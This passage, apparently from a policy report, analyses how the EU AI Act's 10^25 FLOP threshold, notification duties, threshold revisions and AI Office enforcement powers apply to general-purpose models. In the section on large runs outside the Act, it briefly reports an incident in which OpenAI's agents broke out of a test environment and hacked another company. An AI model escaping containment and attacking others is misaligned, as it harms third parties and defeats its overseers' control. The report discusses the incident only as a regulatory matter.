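| End of training | Typically 2 to 6 months after the start | The final total | Too late for prevention |

They prefer that the developer notify the Commission when it commits resources to the training run. By then the developer has done its trial runs and can estimate the training compute with high confidence, but it hasn't yet used most of that compute. An earlier trigger would give officials more time but a less reliable figure, and some projects would presumably change or be dropped before training. A later trigger would give a better figure, but only after the developer had spent much of the money.

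It is hard to tell how much warning this gives, because the study's timings are inconsistent. It puts resource commitment between a few days and two weeks before training. Its summary suggests that developers typically know one to three weeks before, while another passage suggests that they settle the allocation of compute three to four weeks before. Under the two-week limit, a developer that commits its chips four weeks ahead must notify at least two weeks before training, while one that commits them three days ahead could notify 11 days into training. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that they had limited public information and that timelines vary considerably between companies.

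The experts also wanted developers to report once they had settled the allocation of compute, again in more detail after training, and a third time once the model was final. They reasoned that an early notification has limited value for assessing risk, because officials cannot test a model that does not exist yet. The experts' work informed the Commission's guidelines, according to the European Commission (2025), but the guidelines on notification provide only for the early report.

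The evidence they recommend is also much fuller. At the point of resource commitment, a developer should be able to supply:

- the number and type of chips for each phase of training, and possibly the network connections if the run is spread over several sites
- expected utilisation in each phase, and the numerical precision
- the method of estimation and its assumptions, including the architecture, the training plan, the size of the dataset and the expected rate of hardware failures
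- the shortest and longest planned duration
- a timeline with milestones and an expected completion date.

With this material, an official could repeat the calculation both from the chips and from the model's design, and check whether the results agree. The two items in the guidelines may allow only one of those calculations, depending on how detailed the developer's description is.

Developers can evidently produce most of this documentation. Erben and colleagues cite Meta's technical paper on its Llama 3 models as an example of the right kind, although it lacks a specific timeline and complete information on the training data. They think the amount of detail should depend on what the regulator intends to verify. They also mention having developers predict a model's test results before full training begins. Poor predictions would show that a developer didn't understand how its model would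 behave.

### Contesting the classification

A provider can accept that its model crosses the threshold but argue that the model does not belong in the systemic-risk class. Article 52 requires the provider to present these arguments with the notification, so a provider that notifies on time may have to argue about a model it hasn't trained yet. The European Commission accepts forecasts in these arguments, such as benchmark scores extrapolated from smaller models.

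The usual argument is that the model lacks "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, and also considers how far its compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP and anything else that affects what it can do. As leading developers use more compute, providers should therefore find it easier to get a model just over the threshold out of the class. But their arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

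A provider may also argue that a model has such capabilities but poses no systemic risk. The Commission has ruled out the most obvious argument for this, that the provider's safety measures keep the risk under control. In its view, such a model still poses systemic risks, and the safety measures are part of how the provider must deal with them.

The Commission strongly advises anyone contesting the classification to describe the model's architecture, number of parameters, training examples, data processing, training techniques and expected use of tools. A company that contests it will therefore probably send much of the technical detail that Erben and colleagues recommended for everyone, while a company that accepts it need send only a compute figure and the method used to reach it.

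Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer. If the Commission intends to reject the provider's arguments, it must first send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. Submitting arguments does not suspend the provider's other duties for systemic-risk models, such as assessing and reducing risks. Those duties apply from the moment the model meets the threshold, as the Commission confirms in its general FAQ, so notifying early doesn't bring them forward. In the 90-day run, they start on day 75.

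If the Commission accepts the arguments, the model leaves the class when the provider receives the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if it learns that the decision relied on seriously incomplete or incorrect information. For example, a developer that persuaded the Commission with forecasts of mediocre test scores would have to notify it again if the finished model scored far higher.

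### Designation by the Commission

In two situations, Article 52 also lets the Commission itself place a model in the systemic-risk class. One is when a provider should have notified the Commission but did not. If the Commission learns of the model some other way, it may designate it, and the provider's duties then date back to when the model met the threshold. The Commission may also fine the provider for failing to notify.

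The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the class if it judges that the model matches the leading ones in what it can do or in how much impact it has. It may act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. The Commission must apply the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, and a separate Commission FAQ explains that factors other than compute, such as a model's autonomy or use of tools, can be decisive. The provider's duties start when it learns of the decision, because it had no threshold to monitor.

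A provider in this second situation can request a reassessment after six months if it gives objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the designation. If the Commission keeps the model in the class, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

### One notification for many versions

Developers constantly update their models and often sell several versions at once, but all versions a provider builds on one large pre-training run count as a single model. The European Commission chose this broad definition because developers compress models, merge their weights and use one to train another, which makes it difficult to decide what counts as a separate model.

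The definition helps the Commission by preventing a developer from restarting the count at each release, but it also limits what the Commission learns, because a model crosses the threshold only once. Suppose the developer of the 90-day model reports 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to the Commission, then uses another 1.8 × 10^25 on further training over the following year and releases the results under three product names. The model's total is now 3.0 × 10^25, but the guidelines on notification do not require the developer to send a revised figure, so the Commission's record may still show 1.2 × 10^25. Under Euratom rules, by contrast, a fuel plant reports changes in its stock every month.

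Each new large pre-training run starts a new model, which the developer must notify to the Commission if the compute is high enough. At present the Commission probably receives a new notification for each major generation of models. Erben and colleagues warn that developers could be moving towards continuous training, in which they keep updating a model without clear start and end points. They suggest requiring notification when a developer commits to a training programme that it expects to exceed the threshold within a set period. That would settle when the first notification is due, but under the Commission's definition the developer might not have to send another for that model, however long it kept training it.

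### Technical documentation and model reports

The revised total should be in the developer's own files. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and to keep it up to date throughout the model's life. According to Erben and colleagues, the contents listed in Annex XI include the compute used for training, the training time, the design of the model and its training process, and the known or estimated energy consumption.

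This goes well beyond the notification. If the documentation for the 90-day run gave 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and a training time of 7,776,000 seconds, an official could work out an average speed of about 1.54 × 10^18 FLOP per second. Reaching that speed would take about 1,560 of the H100 chips in the earlier example running at their peak, or about 3,900 at a realistic 40 per cent utilisation. The official would still need to know which chips the developer used, but the two figures would give a rough idea of the cluster's size.

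Annex XI also covers far more models, because it applies from the lower threshold of about 10^23 FLOP, where providers have no duty to notify. Providers of open-source models may be exempt if the model is not in the systemic-risk class. But providers hand over the documents only on request. The European Commission explains that the AI Office can request them, and that national authorities can ask the Office to obtain information for them. Companies that build products on a model get different documents, mainly about how to use it and what data went into it.

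A third set of records comes from the Code of Practice, a voluntary code that independent experts wrote to help providers meet their duties under the Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to providers of systemic-risk models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the chapter covers how providers identify, assess, reduce and report risks throughout a model's life, with a focus on assessments before the model goes on the market. Companies that sign up to it write a Safety and Security Framework on their general approach to these risks, and a Model Report on how they applied that approach to a particular model.

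Providers send the framework and the Model Report to the AI Office without a specific request, unlike the technical documentation. The European Commission lists both among the documents that providers submit through EU SEND. The Model Report is due by the time the company places the model on the market, so it can describe the finished model. It therefore partly serves the purpose of the later notifications that Erben and colleagues proposed, although it is about risk and covers the amount of computing at most as background. A provider that hasn't signed the code must instead report to the Office how it intends to comply with the Act.

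For a typical systemic-risk model, the Commission receives an estimate of compute around the start of training and a report on risks around release. It sees the final compute, training time and energy use only if it asks for them.

### The public list

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting intellectual property and trade secrets, but sets no date for the first version. As of early December 2026, 16 months after the duty to notify began, the Commission does not appear to have published the list or disclosed how many notifications it has received.

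In September 2026 the Commission would not comment on which model versions were available in the EU, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), which cites the German technology site heise. A published list would have partly answered that question, although whether a model is available is separate from whether its provider has notified the Commission about it.

On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, with additional questions for those with systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents such providers. The Office must have some working list of its own of companies with systemic-risk models, since it had to choose which providers would get the additional questions.

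The Commission may have delayed because a notification can concern an unannounced model, and publishing its name could reveal commercial plans. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply, so a list published today might omit some familiar products. Neither reason would prevent the Commission from listing models that are already on sale and whose providers have notified them. But Article 52(6) requires only a list of models, so the Commission could publish it without any FLOP figures.

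## Which models does the threshold reach, and which does it miss?

A developer must notify the Commission of a training run that passes the threshold of 10^25 FLOP and produces a general-purpose model that the developer is bringing to the EU market. Other runs stay out of the Commission's records unless it learns of the model some other way and designates it.

### Where the number came from

The 10^25 FLOP threshold dates from 2023, as Bertuzzi points out, and the Parliament and the Council settled the Act's final terms that December. Erben and colleagues think lawmakers probably wanted to capture models at least as advanced as the best of the time. Estimates by the research group Epoch AI fit that explanation. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about 5 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, announced that December.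 The start-up Inflection reported 1.0 × 10^25 for its Inflection-2 model, which is right at the threshold, since the presumption applies only above 10^25.

Training compute for leading language models has kept growing about fivefold a year. The biggest model of 2023 used about five times the threshold. The largest run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or about fifty times the threshold.

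### How many models are above it

Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models with an estimated 10^25 FLOP or more, and another 22 that are probably below the threshold but might not be. The website Tech Jack Solutions gave Epoch's count as 12 on 20 April 2026 and as more than 30 on 2 May, and suggested that either new releases or a revised method explained the jump. A simpler explanation may be that the first figure was a count of developers and the second a count of models, since the 33 models come from 12 developers.

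The true number in December 2026 is certainly higher than 33, because the newest models on the list date from mid-2025 and even Grok 4 is missing. The list also doesn't show how many notifications the Commission should have received, because Epoch counted models regardless of where their developers sell them and included Llama 4 Behemoth while Meta was still training it.

Many of the estimates are rough. Epoch rates nine of the 33 as high-precision and ten as speculative. Where a developer had published too little, Epoch often estimated compute from the model's test scores, using the relationship between the two in models whose training compute is known. When it tried this method on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is below the threshold, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25,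 which is above it.

Forecasters expect the number of models above the threshold to grow quickly, but their estimates vary widely. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Erben and colleagues projected the cumulative count for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their projections ranged from 25 to 2,007 models.

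Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts the number of models above 10^26 FLOP, ten times the Act's threshold. It projects the size of each year's largest training run from spending, chip prices and training time, then assumes the other models are distributed below it in roughly the pattern seen since 2010. The median forecast is about 30 models by the start of 2027 (about 10 in the cautious scenario and about 80 in the aggressive one) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. These figures exclude unannounced models.

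### The dispute over raising it

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). It mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons, but doesn't specify whether the threshold should rise or fall.

There are arguments for both lowering and raising the threshold. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a regulator who wants to keep covering models with that capability has to lower the threshold. Erben and colleagues give two reasons for raising it. Society may learn to cope with abilities that were once dangerous, and the regulator can assess only a limited number of models.

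*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold in combination with a rebuttal mechanism, although Article 52 already lets a provider argue that its model should not be classed as systemic. The Commission planned to brief the AI Board, which represents the member states, in September 2025. It preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law.

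Erben and colleagues recommended a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. They think the threshold works best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that 10^25 includes too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They also considered linking the threshold to the frontier, for instance by setting it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. It would then adjust automatically, but developers would find it harder to plan, and leading companies could influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose. They suggest reviews twice a year in the study's summary, but lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body in the detailed discussion.

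Epoch's list gives an idea of what these proposals would do. The table covers the 25 models for which it gives a compute figure.

| Threshold | Models at or above it | Developers | Share of the 25 models' compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP (current) | 25 | 12 | 100% |
| 5 × 10^25 FLOP (a tenth of Grok 4) | 6 | 5 | about 67% |
| 10^26 FLOP (Erben and colleagues) | 2 | 2 | about 49% |

Mistral, based in France, is the only EU developer on the list, and both of its models would drop out under either proposal. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would remove 23 of the 25 models but only about half of the compute, because Grok-3, which would remain, accounts for more than a third of the total. These shares are approximate. The compute estimate for the other remaining model, Claude Opus 4, is speculative, and the model could fall below 10^26.

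If Epoch's median forecast is right, about 30 models will have passed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, so even the higher threshold would soon catch more than 10 to 20 models and would need to keep rising. A rising threshold is reasonable for a regulator choosing which models to examine closely, but awkward for anyone keeping accounts, because a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would appear in one year's records and a similar run would be missing from the next. This trade-off is hard to avoid because the Act uses the same number for the notification and for the presumption behind the heavier safety duties, so a government that wants to spare a company those duties also ends up removing its training runs from the Commission's records.

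The review has not produced a new threshold. In February 2026 it was among the Commission's priorities for the year (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). By April the Commission had not committed to an update, and in late July Article 51 still set the threshold at 10^25. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports on the AI Board's 18 November meeting and mentions a review of technological developments but no decision on the threshold. The Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act by early December, and the Board's next meeting is expected in early March.

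### Capability that training compute doesn't show

Some capable models fall below any plausible threshold because their capability comes from something other than a large training run. One source is inference, the running of a finished model to answer requests. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP to produce a token, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 10^14 FLOP. If the model instead writes 50,000 tokens of intermediate reasoning, does this 100 times for the same question, and returns the best result, it produces 5 million tokens and uses 10^18 FLOP, ten thousand times as much. The answer may be much better, but the compute used to train the model is the same.

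*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the illustration of a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can reason at length or try repeatedly. It also describes four ways around training thresholds that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a model, and using more compute for inference. The Commission's counting rules address much of the first three by including the compute used to produce inherited weights. They don't address the fourth, because inference counts only when it produces something like private training data.

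Epoch suspects that OpenAI's small reasoning models, o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, were all trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. It doesn't use test scores to estimate the training compute of reasoning models, because their scores partly reflect the computation they use while answering. As developers rely more on inference, outsiders can learn less about a model's training from its performance.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, leaves even more computation uncounted. For example, a company could train a teacher model with 10^27 FLOP and keep it in-house. The teacher uses 400 billion parameters per token and writes 2 trillion tokens of private text, which takes 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The company then trains a model with 50 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, including that text, which takes another 6 × 10^24 FLOP. It sells only this smaller model in Europe.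 The model's official total is 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, because the teacher's own training doesn't count. That is below the threshold, so the company doesn't have to notify the Commission, even though the teacher's training accounts for more than 99 per cent of the computation behind the product.

If the company also sold the teacher in Europe, it would have to notify the Commission about that model, and the largest run would be on record. The heavier duties would still not apply to the smaller model, however much it had learned from the teacher.

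Efficiency gains work more slowly. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10^23 in 2026. Many more developers could then produce it without coming near the threshold. Erben and colleagues cite an example from school-level mathematics, where models had needed about 34 billion parameters to solve 80 per cent of the problems in a standard test. With better training data, researchers raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45 to 68 per cent, adding about 2 per cent to its training compute.

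That result covers one narrow skill, and smaller models still seem less able to reason across different subjects. Developers have also tended to use efficiency gains to train larger models. A fixed threshold therefore still covers the leading models, but the models just below it get more capable every year.

### ESM3, a biology model below the threshold

ESM3 is a family of models that design proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. This could help with vaccines and treatments, but Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) worry in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that it could also help someone develop a biological weapon. They divided a biological attack into seven steps and judged that ESM3 might make four of them easier. They based these subjective ratings on the model's documentation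 and ran no experiments, and they acknowledge that other researchers think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk.

Their legal argument starts from Article 51(1)(b), which lets the Commission designate models below the threshold. Annex XIII explicitly mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output, and the recitals name lower barriers to weapons development as a systemic risk. On this reading, ESM3 is just the sort of model that lawmakers meant this power to cover.

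But the route is open only to general-purpose models. Qureshi and colleagues argue that ESM3 could qualify, because it passes the billion-parameter mark in recital 98 and can do many different tasks within protein biology. The Act doesn't settle whether that is enough. The Commission's guidelines suggest that it doesn't qualify, because of their language criterion and because they give models of physical systems as an example of models that are not general-purpose. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that ESM3 is effectively unregulated under the Act at present.

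The compute figure in their argument needs correcting. They attribute 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters and is free to download. With the 771 billion training tokens they report, the standard formula gives a very different result:

6 × 1.4 × 10^9 × 7.71 × 10^11 ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

The larger figure almost certainly belongs to the 98-billion-parameter version, for which the same formula gives 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 1.07 × 10^24 if the developer went through the data a little more than twice. The small version would have needed about 15 passes through the data to reach 10^23 FLOP, the guidelines' lower threshold. This weakens the case for covering the small version, which most concerns Qureshi and colleagues because anyone can download it and run it without the safety filters on the larger ones. Even if the Commission dropped the language criterion,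 the small version would probably still fall below the compute threshold for a general-purpose model, and the Commission would have to rely on its power to judge individual cases.

Qureshi and colleagues suggest that the quickest remedy is for the Commission to interpret "general-purpose" broadly and designate ESM3, preferably revising the guidelines as well. Amending the Act so that a model can pose systemic risk without being general-purpose would be more robust, but would take years. They also suggest adding biological models to the EU's export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. Designation looks unlikely soon. According to *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026), the Commission moved work on the criteria for designating systemic-risk models down its list of priorities for 2026.

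Epoch looked for biology models above 10^25 FLOP and found none. The compute threshold would have to fall by a factor of about ten to reach the largest ESM3 model, and by a factor of more than a thousand to reach the one anyone can download. A threshold that low would also catch hundreds of ordinary language models. Testing what a specialised model like ESM3 can do makes far more sense than lowering the compute threshold.

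### Large runs outside the Act

A company has to notify the Commission of a model above the threshold only if it sells the model in Europe, wherever it trained it. If it trains a model with 10^27 FLOP in a European data centre but sells it only in Asia or America, it has nothing to notify. A model above the threshold that was trained in Texas must be notified if it goes on sale in Europe. The Commission's records would therefore contain little information about how anyone uses the computing capacity located in Europe.

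The threshold's reach is less certain for models used only internally. Recital 97 exempts a developer that uses its own model purely for internal processes, provided that these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company that uses an unreleased model to sort its own archive would probably be exempt. If the model writes training data for a product the company sells in Europe, the company could argue that this use is internal, and the Commission could reply that the product depends on it. Ansari cites an analysis in which Pistillo finds only narrow exceptions for AI systems in internal use, but Ansari adds that the practical obligations remain undeveloped.

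The threshold may also miss models that a developer is still testing. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act's scope until the model is placed on the market or put into service, and the definition of a general-purpose model has a matching exception. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked another company. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises a New York Times report that the incident fell into a "murky area" for enforcement, because the Act generally exempts testing before release.

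Notification is often due before training starts, and the extra safety duties can begin in the middle of a run. Neither rule would make much sense if the Act did not apply before release, yet the exclusion in Article 2(8), read literally, covers almost everything a developer does before launch. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but lawyers could argue over whether a test meant to stay in a closed environment becomes a real-world test when the agents get out.

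One way to reconcile these provisions is to read the exclusion as protecting genuine research models, while a developer that intends to release a model has duties from the start. This would preserve the early notification but make a company's legal position depend on its plans. A developer could train a very large model as research, use it in-house for a year and decide only then whether to sell it. Until the EU's Court of Justice rules, developers and the Commission can each defend their own reading.

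### Objections to a risk test and to an accounting rule

In 2024 the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker published a general critique of compute thresholds. According to Ansari's summary, she considers them shortsighted because risk does not rise steadily with training compute, the relationship between the two keeps changing, and much of what a model can do depends on how people optimise and use it after training.

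Erben and colleagues defend thresholds but accept that the link between compute and capability shifts over time, so they would use the threshold only to find the current leading models and would update it regularly. They also accept that compute is a poor guide to how well a model will do any particular task. But they argue that later improvements work only on a model that has had enough initial training, so a developer that cuts compute to avoid the rules also gives up capability. If a dangerous model still falls below the threshold, the Commission can designate it.

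Their answer on the use of models after training is weaker. They acknowledge that the boundary between training and deployment is disappearing, and Ansari notes that their framework covers only training and leaves enforcement at the inference stage as an open problem. They would still keep compute as the measure, mainly because a regulator can have an estimate of it before the model exists, outsiders may be able to check that estimate, and only developers with a lot of money use large amounts. They know of no other measure that does as well on all of these points.

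This defence of the threshold as a risk test depends on somebody updating it. The Commission hasn't done so since lawmakers chose the threshold in 2023, so Hooker's objection about the changing relationship between compute and risk applies more strongly to the current Act than to the version Erben and colleagues recommend. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) add an objection that no update would answer. A small model built into critical infrastructure can do widespread damage, while a huge model that few people use may do very little, and training compute doesn't measure where a model is used or how many people use it.

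Most of this matters much less for an accounting rule. Euratom's ledgers include uranium far below weapons grade, and nobody takes an entry as proof of danger. A compute account could likewise record a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP without implying that the model is risky. Changes in efficiency would affect only the threshold below which runs aren't worth recording. Distillation would also matter little, as long as the account included the teacher model's training run.

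Inference is a problem for both purposes because it gives a model abilities that its training total doesn't reflect, and it occupies chips that could otherwise be used for training. Records of training runs alone don't show what those chips were doing.

The legal exclusions, which Hooker's critique doesn't address, leave the largest gaps in a compute account because they can omit even the largest runs, depending on where a company sells a model or what it plans to do with it. Suppose an official knew that a company's chips could have performed 10^27 FLOP in a year but had notifications for only 2 × 10^26. The rest might be inference, failed experiments, a model for another market or a run that the company should have reported, and the official could not tell which from the notifications alone.

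## What can the AI Office demand to see?

The AI Office can demand any information it needs to check whether a model's provider is complying with the AI Act, as well as access to the model itself, including its weights and source code. It has no power to enter the data centre where the provider trained the model, or to demand anything from the cloud company or chip supplier used for the training run. In July 2026 lawmakers gave the Office a right to inspect premises, but only to supervise certain AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, and they left its powers over models unchanged.

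### Powers over model providers

Article 88, reproduced on activeMind.legal's *Article 88* page, gives the Commission exclusive powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. National market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale, can ask the Commission to use these powers when they need help with their own tasks.

| Article | Power or right | Trigger | Whom it binds | Penalty |
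|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 | Monitor compliance and receive complaints | None needed for monitoring | Model providers | None specific to monitoring |
| 90 | Receive alerts from the scientific panel | The panel suspects a concrete EU-level risk or an unrecognised systemic-risk model | The AI Office, which must respond | None |
| 91 | Request documents and information | A need to assess compliance, or a justified request from the panel | The model's provider | Fine for refusal or for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers |
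| 92 | Evaluate the model | Inadequate information under Article 91, or an investigation of systemic risks | The model's provider | Fine for failing to give access |
| 93 | Request corrective measures, up to recall | The measure is necessary and appropriate | The model's provider | Fine for failing to comply |
| 94 | Procedural rights | Enforcement against a provider | The Commission | None |
| 101 | Impose fines | An intentional or negligent breach | The model's provider | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

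Article 89 is the vaguest. It lets the Office take "the necessary actions" to monitor providers, including whether they follow approved codes of practice, according to the *Article 89* page of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI. Recital 164, on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* page, ties investigations to the powers provided elsewhere in the Act. Article 89 is therefore better read as permission to follow the market, study what companies publish and talk to them than as permission to visit a data centre.

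The same article lets downstream providers (companies that build AI systems on a general-purpose model) complain to the Commission. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), the channel is for suspected breaches of Articles 53 to 55. Those articles cover documentation, EU representatives and the safety duties for systemic-risk models, but the duty to notify is in Article 52. A downstream provider that suspects a developer failed to notify would probably have to complain about the missing safety work instead.

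The scientific panel can raise the missing notification directly. The European Commission's *Article 90* page lists two grounds for a qualified alert, one of which is that a model meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The Commission's rules for the panel require at least a simple majority to support an alert. According to SpringLex's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025), the Office then has two weeks from receiving the complete alert to process it, and must either use its powers under Articles 91 to 93 or close the alert. The panel can gather evidence on its own initiative, but it cannot demand anything from a company and must ask the Commission to request any company records it needs.

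### Requests for documents and information

According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the AI Office can demand the documentation that providers must already keep, which includes the compute and training time for each model, and any additional information necessary to assess the provider's compliance with the Act. Since compliance includes the duty to notify, the Office can ask for the records behind a compute estimate, such as the number of chips, logs of their activity and the number of training tokens.

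A request under Article 91 must state its legal basis and purpose, the information the Office wants, the deadline and the possible fines. The Act sets no minimum or maximum deadline. The company's authorised representatives or its lawyers supply the answers, and the company is responsible for any errors in them. The Office therefore receives answers the company has prepared, and it cannot use Article 91 to summon the engineer who managed the training run and ask how many chips were working on a particular day.

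Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) predicted that some of the Commission's habits from competition cases would carry over to AI. Those cases can involve hundreds of thousands of documents, including drafts, which the Commission values as evidence of what a company really intended. Drafts could be equally useful under the AI Act because the notification deadline depends on what the developer knew. If a developer notified in March but an internal training plan from January already estimated 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, the notification was late.

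### Evaluations, corrective measures and fines

The European Commission's *Article 92* page lists two grounds on which the Office may evaluate a model, and the Office must consult the AI Board in either case. It may evaluate any general-purpose model to check whether the provider is complying with the Act, but only if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also evaluate models in the systemic-risk class to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the panel.

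If the Office finds a problem, it can turn to Article 93. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may request that a provider:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern"
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

This part of the power covers Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 52, so the Commission cannot use it to order a missing notification. It can get much the same result by designating the model on its own initiative and fining the provider. If, during talks, the provider of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

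Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the requests, evaluations and measures as powers designed to escalate in sequence. The Act requires only parts of that sequence. The Office can evaluate compliance only after an exchange of information has proved inadequate, and it can order the reduction of a systemic risk only after an evaluation. But it can investigate systemic risks without a prior request, and it can withdraw a model whenever doing so is necessary and appropriate.

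Article 94 gives model providers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product checks. Under that law, an authority must state its exact grounds, explain how the company can appeal, and normally hear the company before acting.

According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the maximum fine is the same whether a provider breaks a rule, lies in response to a request or withholds access to a model. It is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion. Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and hear its response. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

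Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments, which are charges that build up each day until a company complies. But it does so only in a sentence on how to set the amount, and it doesn't expressly give the Commission power to impose them. A provider that refuses to hand over its training logs faces a large fine, but it is doubtful that the Commission can add a charge for each day of refusal.

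### Technical access to a model

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, sets out how evaluations work. When the European Commission requests access, it must specify in its decision the technical means, the parts of the model it wants to examine, the conditions and the deadline. It can also set minimum speeds and response times, which would prevent a provider from offering a connection too slow for serious testing.

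Under the regulation, evaluators may use an application programming interface (API), which lets software send requests to a model and receive its responses. This shows them roughly what a customer would see. They may also get internal access, the source code, the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and they may inspect and change the system's state while the model is running. With the weights, they could count the parameters and, given suitable hardware, run the model themselves. Evaluators can get every level of access that the provider gives its own employees, so they could see versions of the model that the public cannot.

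Infrastructure that hosts a model ordinarily means the machines that run it for users, which may be in a different place from the cluster that trained it. The list isn't exhaustive, and a company may train and host a model on the same machines. But the regulation does not mention training clusters, so the Commission would have to argue that access to them was covered.

The Commission can require a provider to switch off logging that could record what evaluators do, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. Otherwise the provider might learn the test questions and train the model to answer them.

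The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations for it. It normally selects them through a public call for expressions of interest, and it may create a standing list of experts it can appoint without another selection. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly or hire experts under the EU's procurement rules. Before appointing an expert, it must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether they have had contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests and have adequate security arrangements.

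These checks could complicate an evaluation of compute, since many people with experience of very large training runs have worked for the companies that carry them out. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, but the provider under evaluation may object to the appointment. The Commission may end the appointment if the provider proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert does not meet the criteria.

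### The provider's safeguards

The Commission published a draft of the regulation in March 2026. PPC Land (2026) quoted it at length, and the law firm CMS summarised its main points in *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The Commission kept most of the draft but changed several details.

| Subject | Draft, March 2026 | Final text, July 2026 |
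|---|---|---|
| Minimum time to answer preliminary findings | 14 days | 21 days |
| Logs of the evaluators' activity | Provider may have to disable and remove logging | Provider may have to disable logging |
| Usual way to choose experts | Open and transparent selection procedure | Call for expressions of interest, with an optional standing list |
| Expert's past contracts | Previous 12 months | At least the previous 12 months |

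The final text allows employee-level access, the broadest form, despite an objection from AI & Partners, a Dutch business association. AI & Partners argued that this would set a different standard for each provider, since companies give their staff different rights. It wanted the Commission to limit itself to access "necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives". The final text instead requires any access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", a looser test than necessity.

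AI & Partners also complained that providers could not contest the terms before having to comply. The final regulation lets a provider ask for more time, but creates no procedure for disputing the access itself. The provider can challenge the decision in the EU courts, but the decision normally stays in force during the challenge.

Most of the safeguards apply later, when the Commission is considering a fine. A provider has at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, but this minimum does not cover its response to a request for access. The answer may be up to 50 pages long, plus annexes of evidence. The provider can see the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets removed. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the full file, and they may not share its contents with the provider.

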